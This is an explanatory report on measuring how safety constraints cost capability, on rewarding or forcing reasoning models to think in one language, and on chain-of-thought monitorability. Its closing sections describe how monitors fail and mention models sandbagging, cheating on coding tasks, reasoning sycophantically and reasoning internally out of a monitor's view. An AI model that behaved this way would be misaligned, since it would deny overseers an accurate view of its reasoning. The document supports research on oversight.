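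Training noise takes the most compute to measure, and its size varies widely. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent on a 1,000-question test, a range of 7.7 points, although the usual margin of error for a test that size is 3.4 points. They calculated that with this much variation, detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40 training runs of each version. The same formula gives about 100 runs of each for a two-point difference. However, three runs are too few to estimate the variation precisely, and the low score may reflect an occasional training failure. That model omitted the requested answer line on 41 per cent of questions, compared with 10 and 3 per cent for the other two.

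Training was much more stable in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used RL to improve models' programming. Across three seeds, scores had a standard deviation of at most about 0.5 points for models with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 for models with 7 billion. With a standard deviation of 0.5, two runs of each version would be roughly enough to detect a two-point loss. One training recipe may need two runs and another a hundred, so researchers have to repeat at least some of their own runs to find out how many they need.

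### A two-point loss on 500 questions

Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of 500 questions correctly. Under a constraint, it gets 5 per cent of the questions wrong that it previously got right, and 3 per cent right that it previously got wrong.

| | Constrained: right | Constrained: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained: right | 375 | 25 |
| Unconstrained: wrong | 15 | 85 |

The net loss is ten questions, or 2 points. A researcher who treats the two runs as independent, as if each had used different questions, gets a 95 per cent margin of

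1.96 × √[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22)/500] ≈ 5.0 points

A paired analysis compares the two answers to each question. The 460 questions with the same result both times then add almost nothing to the noise, and the margin is

1.96 × √[(0.05 + 0.03 − 0.02²)/500] ≈ 2.5 points

Pairing halves the margin at no cost, but the interval still runs from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 4.5. An experiment of this size would detect a true two-point loss only about 35 per cent of the time. To detect it 80 per cent of the time, the researcher needs

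n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 + 0.03 − 0.02²)/0.02² ≈ 1,560 paired questions

or about 6,500 without pairing. Small experiments also exaggerate the losses they do find. With 500 questions, only a measured loss of about 2.5 points or more counts as significant, so every significant result overstates a true loss of 2.

The example assumes that the two versions get different results on only 8 per cent of questions. Wang found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. At 80 per cent accuracy, with one answer per question, that variance makes the margin 3.5 points and raises the number of questions needed to about 3,100. Averaging several answers per question would lower both figures.

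A paired analysis requires the result for each question, but most published tables give only averages. Researchers may lack paired results even for their own experiments. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested 5,000 problems under each condition but did not link the results across conditions, so its main comparison rested on three averages per condition. Wang also criticises Terminal-Bench, an agent test with fewer than 100 tasks, for reporting error margins that cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks and so omit question noise.

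Treating related questions as independent, another common shortcut, makes margins of error too narrow. A model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, the reading test on which InstructGPT lost points, the standard error tripled. It nearly doubled on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages. When another model grades the answers, the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions add error too. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors ignoring this source of error were 53 to 70 per cent too small in two applications.

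Testing a constraint on many benchmarks raises the risk of finding losses that do not exist. If the constraint has no effect on ten independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level is about 40 per cent. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) corrects for multiple tests and related questions and calculates how many questions a study needs.

### What a 30-question contest can reveal

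Each year's AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Suppose the constrained and unconstrained models each answer every question once, and the constraint turns some right answers wrong but no wrong answers right. The loss must then reach six questions, or 20 points, to be significant on a standard paired test. If the constraint also turns some wrong answers right, the threshold is higher.

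Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine open models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the largest on contests with few questions. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Moving a model to different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points, so the versions with and without a constraint should run on the same machines. DeepSeek tested its language consistency reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), that model's AIME24 score ranged from 41.7 to 61.7 per cent depending on the seed.

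Averaging many attempts per question makes AIME much more useful. If both models' chances of solving each question are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the test, making 64 attempts per question instead of one reduces the margin due to sampling noise from about 21 points to 2.6. That is enough to detect a five-point loss on those 30 questions, but not to establish the same loss on other competition problems. If the effect of the constraint varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the choice of questions alone adds a margin of 3.6 points, however many attempts the model makes.

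Combining contests reduces both kinds of noise. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports three evaluations of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, with eight attempts per question each time. The model's scores on AIME 2024 ranged from 67.9 to 71.7 per cent, while its averages over four contests ranged from 62.2 to 63.5 per cent.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues averaged AIME24, MATH500 and GPQA with equal weight, so the 30 AIME questions counted as much as the 500 from MATH500. The average loss from SafeChain was 7.1 points. If each model answered each question once, as the scores suggest, the unpaired margin of error is about 8.7 points, and AIME24 accounts for more than four-fifths of the variance. Wang's rule of thumb suggests that pairing would narrow the margin to about 6 points, making the loss barely significant. The loss from DirectRefusal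 was 30.9 points with a margin of about 8, so chance in testing cannot explain it. None of these margins includes training noise.

### Showing that a loss is small

The data in the 500-question example are compatible with a loss of 4.5 points, even though a paper could correctly describe them as showing "no significant loss". A small enough test will fail to detect almost any loss. To support the claim that a constraint causes little loss of capability, a researcher can use an equivalence test. They choose the largest acceptable loss, Δ, before the experiment, and then test whether the data rule out a larger one.

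A full equivalence test also excludes large gains. Developers weighing a safety constraint usually care only about losses, so they can use the one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test. At the usual 5 per cent error rate, the constraint passes if

measured loss + 1.645 × standard error < Δ

In the example, the left side is 2 + 1.645 × 1.26, or about 4.1 points. The constraint passes if the developer would accept a loss of up to 5 points but fails if the limit is 3.

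Showing that a capability loss is very small takes a large test. If a constraint causes no loss and the two versions again differ on 8 per cent of questions, a researcher would need about 1,240 paired questions for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the loss is below 2 percentage points, and about 4,950 to show that it is below 1. Few benchmarks in this literature are that large, so supporting a claim that a safeguard does not reduce capability usually takes several benchmarks or many answers per question.

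The result depends heavily on Δ. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing it on a practical requirement, such as a service agreement, instead of picking a round number. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, used a generous limit of 10 points, so all 12 models tested passed as equivalent in the two languages, even though four had significantly different scores, by up to 4.8 points, on 900 matched puzzles. With the same limit and enough questions, SafeChain's seven-point loss would also count as equivalent.

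Researchers can avoid arguments about Δ by reporting the smallest limit their data would pass, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In the example, this limit is 4.1 points, which each developer can compare with the loss they are willing to accept. This figure would be more informative than "no significant difference", and anyone with the paired results can calculate it.

A finding of no loss is reassuring only if there is also evidence that the test could have detected one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) included two ways of speeding up a model that were already known to reduce its quality. The experiment detected both losses and ranked them correctly, although the measured sizes differed from the predictions by about a factor of two. A study of a safety constraint could include a deliberately weakened model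 for the same purpose.

### Converting points into computing power

Two points on one test may represent a much larger loss of ability than two points on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed training computation as a common unit. To express an improvement in this unit, they take a model trained with computation C, measure its score with the improvement, and estimate the training computation C′ that a model would need to reach the same score without it. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain.

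The same method works for losses. If each doubling of computation adds b points, a loss of d points has a compute-equivalent cost of

2^(d/b)

If doubling the computation adds 4 points, making up a 2-point loss takes 2^(2/4), or about 1.41, times the original computation. The paired interval in the example, from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 4.5, becomes a range from 0.92 to 2.2 times the original computation. The value of b, the number of points added per doubling, matters just as much. If it were 2 instead of 4, making up the same loss would take twice the original computation.

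In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model so that its knowledge of biology stayed in a separate set of parameters, which they then deleted. Reaching the same performance on other subjects took about 6 per cent more training computation, a multiplier of about 1.06. Reports should state whether a multiplier refers to training or inference.

The simple formula assumes that scores rise by the same amount with each doubling of computation. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a straight line fitted on this assumption predicts mathematics scores well up to about twice the computation used to fit it, but is less dependable for coding and planning. A constraint whose effect equals a 1.41-fold difference in computation is within that range, while a tenfold difference is an extrapolation.

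Over longer RL runs, the curve flattens. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how the success rate R grows with computation C, and fitted the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Rearranging gives the computation needed to reach a chosen success rate:

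C = C_mid × [(R − R₀)/(A − R)]^(1/B)

A constraint that only slows learning changes C_mid or B, and more computation can make up the loss. If a constraint lowers the ceiling A, however, the required computation grows without limit as the target R approaches the new ceiling, and no amount of training reaches a target above it. Khatri and colleagues found that apparently minor changes could move the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing outputs of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but led to a higher ceiling. A limit on the length of reasoning could therefore look beneficial in a short experiment but reduce performance in a long one. Three repeated runs gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02, so even experiments on this scale might not detect a two-point drop.

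Some tasks cannot be completed with any amount of computation, such as downloading a file when an agent has no internet access. More computation might restore the agent's average score by helping it solve other tasks, but the resulting multiplier would not reflect that users still cannot complete the blocked ones. Researchers should report such tasks separately.

A multiplier also applies only to the benchmark and scale at which it was measured. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the training behind InstructGPT improved instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the computation would, but gave no benefit on many language benchmarks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the multiplier as a function of scale, because some changes to training matter more in larger runs. Estimating that function takes models of many sizes, and *LeRoPE* (2026) warns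 that drawing straight lines between a few widely spaced sizes overstates the multiplier.

### Curves of safety against performance

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) defines capability loss at a fixed safety level, either as a drop in score or as the amount of training computation equivalent to that drop. Most safety methods have a setting that controls their strength, such as a filter's threshold or the number of training examples. A developer can run a method at several settings, plot capability loss against safety, and read off the loss at the safety level they require.

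Suppose method A lowers a model's capability score by 1 point when it stops 80 per cent of harmful answers and by 12 points when it stops 95 per cent. Method B lowers the score by 4 and 6 points at the same levels. A is better for a developer who needs to stop 80 per cent, and B is better for one who needs to stop 95 per cent. A study that tested A at its weak setting and B at its strong one would report drops of 1 and 6 points, which would make A look better even for the developer who needs 95 per cent.

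Choosing between methods is easier when one method's curve is better at every level. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to prevent models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, and varied the threshold so that each filter removed between 3 and 50 per cent of the training text. Removing tokens consistently did less damage to knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge, which they could not have established with a single threshold for each filter.

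A curve can still omit a drawback that neither axis measures. In Shilov and colleagues' biology experiment, their method removed more biology knowledge than data filtering did at any given level of performance on other subjects, but it needed more training to reach that level. They added lines of equal computation to the graph, which show the extra training.

The noise described above also affects each point on a curve, so a researcher should use new questions to retest the setting that appears best.

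## Rewarding or forcing reasoning in one language

Some reasoning models change language partway through a chain of thought. For example, a model given a problem in Chinese may start reasoning in Chinese, insert English phrases and finish in English. An overseer who reads only one of the two languages misses part of the reasoning. A multilingual model used as a monitor may follow it better, but a person still has to read the passages it flags. Developers can discourage mixing during training or block it while the model runs, and researchers have measured how each method affects accuracy.

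### Why models mix languages

RL that scores only the final answer does not reward reasoning in one language. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* compares models from the same family on Chinese versions of the 500 MATH500 problems. Qwen2.5-32B, which had only been through pretraining, switched languages on 14.8 per cent of them. The version fine-tuned to follow instructions, mostly on single-language text, did so on 8.8 per cent. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that had also been through RL, did so on 77.4 per cent, with an average of about seven switches per problem.

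The same study followed a model with 1.5 billion parameters through RL on mathematics. At the start, 25 per cent of its answers to English problems mixed languages, and by step 1,800 all of them did. Early in training, mixed answers earned more reward than single-language answers, so RL reinforced them. The paper calls this advantage consistent, but at step 1,200 the single-language answers scored higher (0.61 against 0.56). Every percentage in the series is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests a small sample.

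Mixing languages can be useful to a model. For example, the English word "undefined" takes one token, while its Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. QwQ-32B-Preview also used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division". It sometimes switched language completely when it was stuck, often without reaching the right answer.

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, tested twelve models and found that language mixing was most common when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese, and that it generally increased with the difficulty of the task. Reasoning therefore tends to be hardest to read on the hardest problems. Comparing mixed answers with unmixed ones is also weak evidence of the effect of mixing, because the mixed answers tend to come from harder problems. To isolate that effect, researchers have to change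 the language of reasoning themselves and measure how accuracy changes.

### DeepSeek's language consistency reward

DeepSeek noticed language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, and suggested that the cause might be pretraining text that was mostly Chinese and English. When it trained DeepSeek-R1, it added a language consistency reward, which is the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language:

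R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

R = R_accuracy + R_language

The effect of this sum depends on the RL algorithm. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

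Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 for accuracy and a model gives four correct answers, three entirely in English and one with 4 per cent of its words in Chinese. The rewards are 2, 2, 2 and 1.96, and the last answer gets A = −1.73. If all four answers were in English and one was wrong, the rewards would be 2, 2, 2 and 1, and the wrong answer would also get −1.73. A small lapse in language can therefore get as large a penalty as a mistake if the answers are otherwise equal. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, accuracy mostly determines Aᵢ.

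The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports an ablation of this reward. DeepSeek ran the ablation on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a much smaller model than DeepSeek-R1, for about 5,000 steps. Language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and stayed stable with it. Scores on the AIME mathematics contest were comparable either way, but scores on the LiveCodeBench programming test were slightly lower with the reward.

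DeepSeek published these results as curves and did not give figures for the gaps between them. The scale for language consistency starts at about 0.86, so even the model without the reward kept most of its words in the target language. The scale for LiveCodeBench runs from about 38 to 50 per cent, and the one for AIME from about 45 to 63 per cent. Each range covers both curves and any change during training, so the coding loss was well under 12 points, and the word "slight" suggests it was only a few.

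DeepSeek mentions neither repeated seeds nor error bars. If its runs varied as much as those of the 7-billion-parameter models in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, a gap of up to 2 or 3 points between two single runs could be due to chance. A gap that persists over thousands of steps is better evidence than a gap at a single step, but the points on a curve all come from the same run, so the same chance variation can affect many of them. The ablation makes a large loss on these two tests unlikely, but it does not establish that the small coding loss is real.

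The ablation is even weaker evidence about large models, because DeepSeek reports no version of the full DeepSeek-R1 trained without the reward. The 7-billion-parameter model had also learned to reason by imitating examples before the experiment began, so the ablation measures the reward's effect on further RL, not on learning to reason. Later papers often overlook the difference between the two models. *The Impact of Language Mixing*, for example, cites the result as a loss of accuracy in DeepSeek-R1.

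DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer output they can read. Readable output also helps an overseer, but DeepSeek did not test whether the reward made the model easier to monitor. The reward did not remove all language mixing. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* found that DeepSeek-R1 still switched languages on 27.1 per cent of the Chinese MATH500 problems, although only 0.38 per cent of its tokens were in the other language. It never switched on the English versions.

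### Blocking other languages while the model runs

The same study also used constrained decoding to stop QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English words when it answered Chinese prompts, while still allowing mathematical notation. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 points (p = 0.0017 on a paired test), which corresponds to a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 9 points, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the drop. However, the paper acknowledges that blocking tokens may itself harm performance, apart from the loss of any benefit the model gets from using two languages.

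The same constraint raised accuracy on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. Without the constraint, the model did better on these questions in Chinese (87.7 per cent) than in English translation (84.3 per cent), yet it still tended to switch to English. The constraint prevented this switching, which usually helps but lowered accuracy on this test.

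Individual language switches also vary in their effect. The researchers generated answers with and without a switch at particular points in the reasoning. In one set of 2,144 such points from MATH500, the switch turned a wrong answer into a right one 11 per cent of the time, did the reverse 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise made no difference. They then trained a small classifier to predict which switches would help, and used it to block or force switches as the model wrote. This raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on MATH500 and 2.9 on Gaokao Cloze, so banning all switching gives up some accuracy that a more selective rule would keep.

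Wang and colleagues controlled the script, or writing system, instead of the language. They gave logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie to three models of 14 to 70 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They blocked every token outside the chosen script during the chain of thought but did not restrict the final answer. The table shows average accuracy.

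| Language of the puzzle | No constraint (%) | Own script (%) | Latin script (%) | Chinese characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83 | 82 | 82 | 57 |
| French | 70 | 71 | 71 | 51 |
| Chinese | 66 | 65 | 56 | 65 |
| Japanese | 32 | 33 | 53 | 31 |
| Arabic | 31 | 29 | 45 | 41 |
| Hindi | 35 | 5 | 59 | 39 |

Restricting reasoning to the puzzle's script caused almost no loss of accuracy in English and Chinese, but reduced accuracy in Hindi from 35 per cent to 5 per cent. The paper calls the native script consistently the worst choice for Hindi, Arabic and Japanese, but on average the restriction barely changed accuracy in Arabic and Japanese.

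The Latin-script constraint let the models reason about French puzzles in English, so their unchanged score does not show that they can reason in French without scoring lower. The Hindi result may exaggerate the loss in larger models. Wang and colleagues tested the full DeepSeek-R1 only without the constraint, and it solved at least 81 per cent of the puzzles in every language at every level of difficulty.

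The loss in capability therefore depends heavily on who needs to read the reasoning. An overseer who reads English would want the Latin-script constraint, which raised accuracy on the Hindi, Arabic and Japanese puzzles by 14 to 24 points. But for a Hindi-speaking user checking the reasoning, the useful constraint would be the one that nearly destroyed the model's performance. Most studies of language forcing address this second user's need, so their results can make readable reasoning seem to reduce capability more than it does for an English-speaking overseer.

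### Training models to reason in the user's language

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Natively*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek used in its ablation. They gave it mathematics questions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, and called the result M-Thinker. Their reward is stricter than DeepSeek's:

R = −1, if the format is wrong or the thought or answer is not entirely in the user's language

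R = R_accuracy × (1 + R_alignment), otherwise

R_accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. R_alignment is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how closely the intermediate results match those in M-Thinker's own English reasoning about the same problem. A wrong answer in the right language earns 0, while a correct answer in the wrong language earns −1. Under DeepSeek's sum, that correct answer would earn at least as much as the wrong one.

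The table shows results averaged over four runs of MMATH, a set of 374 mathematics problems in ten languages. A correct answer in any language counts toward accuracy.

| Version of the 7-billion-parameter model | Accuracy (%) | Entirely in the user's language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.6 | 25.6 |
| Original, made to restate the question in the user's language | 48.3 | 53.7 |
| RL for accuracy only | 65.4 | 18.2 |
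| RL with a weak language reward | 58.6 | 75.1 |
| M-Thinker, one round of RL | 58.9 | 96.9 |
| M-Thinker, two rounds of RL | 65.0 | 95.5 |

After one round of RL on the same data, the model trained with M-Thinker's reward was 6.6 points less accurate than the model trained for accuracy only. This is a fairer comparison than the one Zhang and colleagues emphasise, in which M-Thinker outperforms the original model even when only answers in the right language count, because the original had not been through this RL. A second round recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. At this small scale, making up for the loss therefore took roughly twice as much RL, plus the compute for the model that rates alignment.

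The languages differ widely around that average. The next table shows the accuracy lost when M-Thinker's reward replaces a reward for accuracy alone, again after one round. The figures for the smaller model come from an earlier version of the paper, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025).

| Language | Loss at 1.5 billion parameters (points) | Loss at 7 billion parameters (points) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.4 | 1.3 |
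| Chinese | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Portuguese | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| French | 10.8 | 5.2 |
| Thai | 12.7 | 11.1 |
| Japanese | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| Korean | 25.3 | 12.9 |

The differences of about a point in English and Chinese are well within the range of random variation. This helps reconcile the study with DeepSeek's ablation, which found comparable mathematics scores on AIME, a contest in English. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained only for accuracy already reasoned in English on nearly all English prompts, so the language reward could change little. On Korean prompts, the same models did all their reasoning in another language, usually English, and the reward moved them away from the language in which they reasoned best.

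The weak language reward in the first table shows why researchers must report whether a constraint took effect. The model received 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the right language. On Korean questions, the reward had no effect on the language the model used, and accuracy was 66.9 per cent, slightly above the 65.2 per cent for RL on accuracy only. On Japanese questions, the model used the right language 91 per cent of the time, and its accuracy fell from 66.1 per cent to 47.0. Averaging the results for the two languages would hide this difference.

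With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues also removed each reward separately.

| | Without alignment reward (%) | With alignment reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without language reward | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| With language reward | 35.8 | 39.9 |

The language reward alone reduced accuracy by 14.3 points. Adding the alignment reward recovered 4.1 of those points, but without the language reward it raised accuracy by only 0.5 points. The alignment reward seems to work mainly by transferring English reasoning ability to other languages, as its designers intended.

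Part of the measured consistency may come from errors in the language-detection software. People who checked 20 answers per language found mixed languages in 7 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers and 29 per cent of the smaller model's, with a rate of 80 per cent in the smaller model's Arabic answers. An overseer relying on the software's score would overestimate how readable the reasoning was.

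### Making correct reasoning easier to find

RL can reinforce correct reasoning in Thai only if the model sometimes produces it. If every attempt at a question fails, all the rewards in the group are equal and the model learns nothing from it. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LANG*, addressed this by giving the model part of a correct solution in the user's language, written by a stronger model. The share of the solution shown at step t was

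p(t) = ½ × [1 + cos(πt/T)]

which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at step T. Languages with more training text lost their hints sooner. The model first practised finishing solutions that were mostly complete, and later had to write them alone. When Fan and colleagues left the full hints in place throughout training, the model came to depend on them and did badly on tests without hints.

The paper's main measure counts an answer as correct only if it is right and entirely in the user's language. On MMATH, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 3.3 per cent after RL without a language reward, 26.3 with a language reward and 28.6 with hints as well. These figures are almost no help in estimating how much the constraint reduces capability, since the measure gives no credit for a correct answer to a Thai question with reasoning in English. They do show that hints improve a model already under the constraint,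 in this case by 2.3 points. The paper's introduction gives the improvement as 24.1 per cent over ordinary GRPO, but its results section gives the same figure as a relative gain over GRPO with a language reward, averaged over four models.

The comparison is fairer on English questions, because both versions reason in English. The version trained by RL without the language reward scored 30.9 per cent on them and the version trained with it scored 30.2 per cent, in line with the small English losses that Zhang and colleagues found.

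Fan and colleagues also tested the models on multilingual tasks outside mathematics, where the language reward often improved scores. RL without the reward lowered the score on MMLU-ProX, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 35.9 per cent to 21.0, while RL with the reward raised it to 39.9. The reward also raised scores on two tests of everyday reasoning, by 1.6 and 2.7 points, but lowered the score on a third by 3.5. The reward may have protected the model's command of other languages while it trained on mathematics. Some of the 19-point gap on MMLU-ProX could come from answers that the scoring software failed to extract, since the test requires an exact match.

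### Mixing languages in the training data

Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, taught a model to reason in the user's language by imitation, without RL. They started from Tiny Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere with 3.35 billion parameters, and trained it on a large amount of English reasoning, translated reasoning in 44 other languages, and ordinary instructions and answers in 67 languages. Most of the 44 languages had fewer than 5,000 reasoning examples. They also trained a second copy of Tiny Aya on the same data, but with all the reasoning in English.

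On prompts in other languages, the twin that reasoned in the user's language scored within about 3 points of the English-reasoning twin on five of six tests. Those five covered grade-school mathematics, instruction following, writing, and physical and cultural reasoning. The first twin reasoned in the user's language at least 93 per cent of the time on every test. On PolyMath, whose problems go up to competition level, it scored 11.1 per cent, against 18.6 per cent for the English-reasoning twin. The loss of 7.5 points is about two-fifths of the English-reasoning twin's score.

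The researchers also tried to make Qwen3.5-4B, a model trained to reason in English, reason in other languages. Asking it to think in the language of the prompt did not lower its PolyMath score, because it still reasoned in English on more than 99 per cent of the problems. Starting its chain of thought with a phrase in the user's language did make it switch. Accuracy then fell from 39.8 to 27.6 per cent on PolyMath and by about 12 points on open-ended writing, but rose from 23.8 to 33.8 per cent on instruction following.

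Mofakhami and colleagues conclude that training is better than forcing. Their results clearly support this for writing but are less clear for hard mathematics. Forcing lowered Qwen's PolyMath score by about 31 per cent, while training lowered Tiny Aya's by about 40 per cent. The models differ in too many ways for these figures to settle the question, and Tiny Aya had no reinforcement learning stage, though Mofakhami and colleagues think adding one would improve its mathematics.

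Forced models still perform poorly in languages with little training text. In the group of fifteen languages with the least web text, which includes Amharic, Khmer and Yoruba, the forced Qwen model scored more than 25 points below the trained Tiny Aya model, while in the group with the most web text it scored 2.7 points above. Comparing two different models does not isolate the effect of forcing, since Qwen may be weak in those languages however it reasons. The forced model also wrote longer chains of thought in languages with less text, and many of the longest repeated the same passage until they ran out of tokens. Forcing can therefore lower accuracy and also use more computing power.

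The training results also depend on what the tests cover. M-Thinker performed strongly on PolyMath, but in Mofakhami and colleagues' tests it scored 30.0 out of 100 for writing in languages other than English, against 85.8 for their own model. They attribute this to its narrow training on mathematics in five languages. Without a score for the model before that training, it is hard to tell how much of the weakness was already there.

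### Why forcing and training give different answers

Constrained decoding does most damage when a model strongly prefers the tokens it blocks. Let m be the total probability that the model gives to forbidden tokens at some step. Blocking them moves the model away from its normal behaviour by

D = −ln(1 − m)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If m is 1 per cent, D is 0.01. If m is 99 per cent, D is 4.6, and the model has to continue from a token it would almost never have chosen. An English prompt rarely leads a model to put much probability on Chinese characters, so the constraint seldom acts. With Hindi prompts it can act at nearly every step. When Wang and colleagues decoded the internal layers of their 70-billion-parameter model as it worked on Hindi puzzles, most of the layers favoured Latin script,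 and Hindi script appeared only in the last few.

Training reduces m because the model learns to prefer the permitted language, and it also gives the model practice at reasoning in that language. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, making the original 7-billion-parameter model restate each question in the user's language lowered its accuracy by 10.3 points, and the model used that language throughout only about half the time. After one round of M-Thinker's training, the same model complied 97 per cent of the time and was no less accurate than before.

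The two designs also use different baselines. M-Thinker scored no lower than the original model but 6.6 points lower than the same model trained with ordinary RL, because the language constraint offset the improvement that ordinary RL would have brought. The loss from forcing matters mainly to someone who needs an existing model's reasoning to be readable and cannot retrain the model.

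## Keeping a model's reasoning readable

A chain of thought written entirely in English can still leave out what an overseer needs to know. Anwar and colleagues describe three ways monitoring fails: the text omits the relevant information, the text includes it in a form that is hard to follow, or the monitor misreads clear text. Language rewards address only part of the second problem. To keep reasoning useful to a monitor, developers may have to use more computing power, give up some kinds of training, train models to be legible, or reject architectures that do more of their reasoning in internal states.

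### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, summarised in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. Intervention evaluations change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint that points to a particular answer, and test whether a monitor can find evidence in the chain of thought that the change affected the model's behaviour. Process evaluations use problems with only a few possible solutions, which experts list in advance, and test whether the monitor can tell which one the model used. Outcome-property evaluations test whether the monitor can predict a result that researchers can check directly, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

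The score is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone. Suppose a model relies on a hint in 100 answers and ignores it in another 100. If the monitor flags 80 of the answers that relied on the hint and 10 of those that did not, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half the answers at random scores 0.25.

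The monitor's alarms become less useful as misbehaviour becomes rarer, even though its score stays the same. If a model cheats on 1 per cent of its tasks, more than nine in ten alarms from the monitor in this example would be false.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* uses a language model to rate each chain of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). These ratings require no examples of misbehaviour, but they don't show whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour.

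Random variation can make monitorability appear to fall when it has not. In its intervention evaluations, OpenAI samples a model 30 times per problem with the intervention and 30 times without it, and estimates the effect as the difference between the two rates of the target behaviour. It originally kept every problem with a positive estimate. But when an intervention has no effect, many estimates are still positive by chance, and the monitor is then scored on detecting an influence that does not exist. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes to this problem an apparent drop late in an RL run on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The revised method uses 60 per cent of the samples to decide whether a problem shows a clear effect and the rest to calculate the score. From about step 600 of that run, too few problems showed a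 clear effect for OpenAI to report a score. Without the correction, a developer might have adopted an unnecessary remedy.

### Running a smaller model for longer

OpenAI tested o3-mini, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking, along with three outside models that give access to their full chains of thought: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. Most were fairly monitorable, and models that thought for longer tended to be more so, but monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can detect sycophantic reasoning.

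To study the effect of model size, OpenAI pretrained a family of models with amounts of computation that varied a hundredfold. It then trained each with RL on the same mathematics, science and coding data and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks. It compared the models' monitorability at equal capability, with capability measured as the average score on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and Codeforces, a set of programming problems.

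OpenAI found that a smaller model at high reasoning effort could match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor. This is likely because a larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning inside the network before writing anything. The smaller model needs more total computing power because it writes many more tokens.

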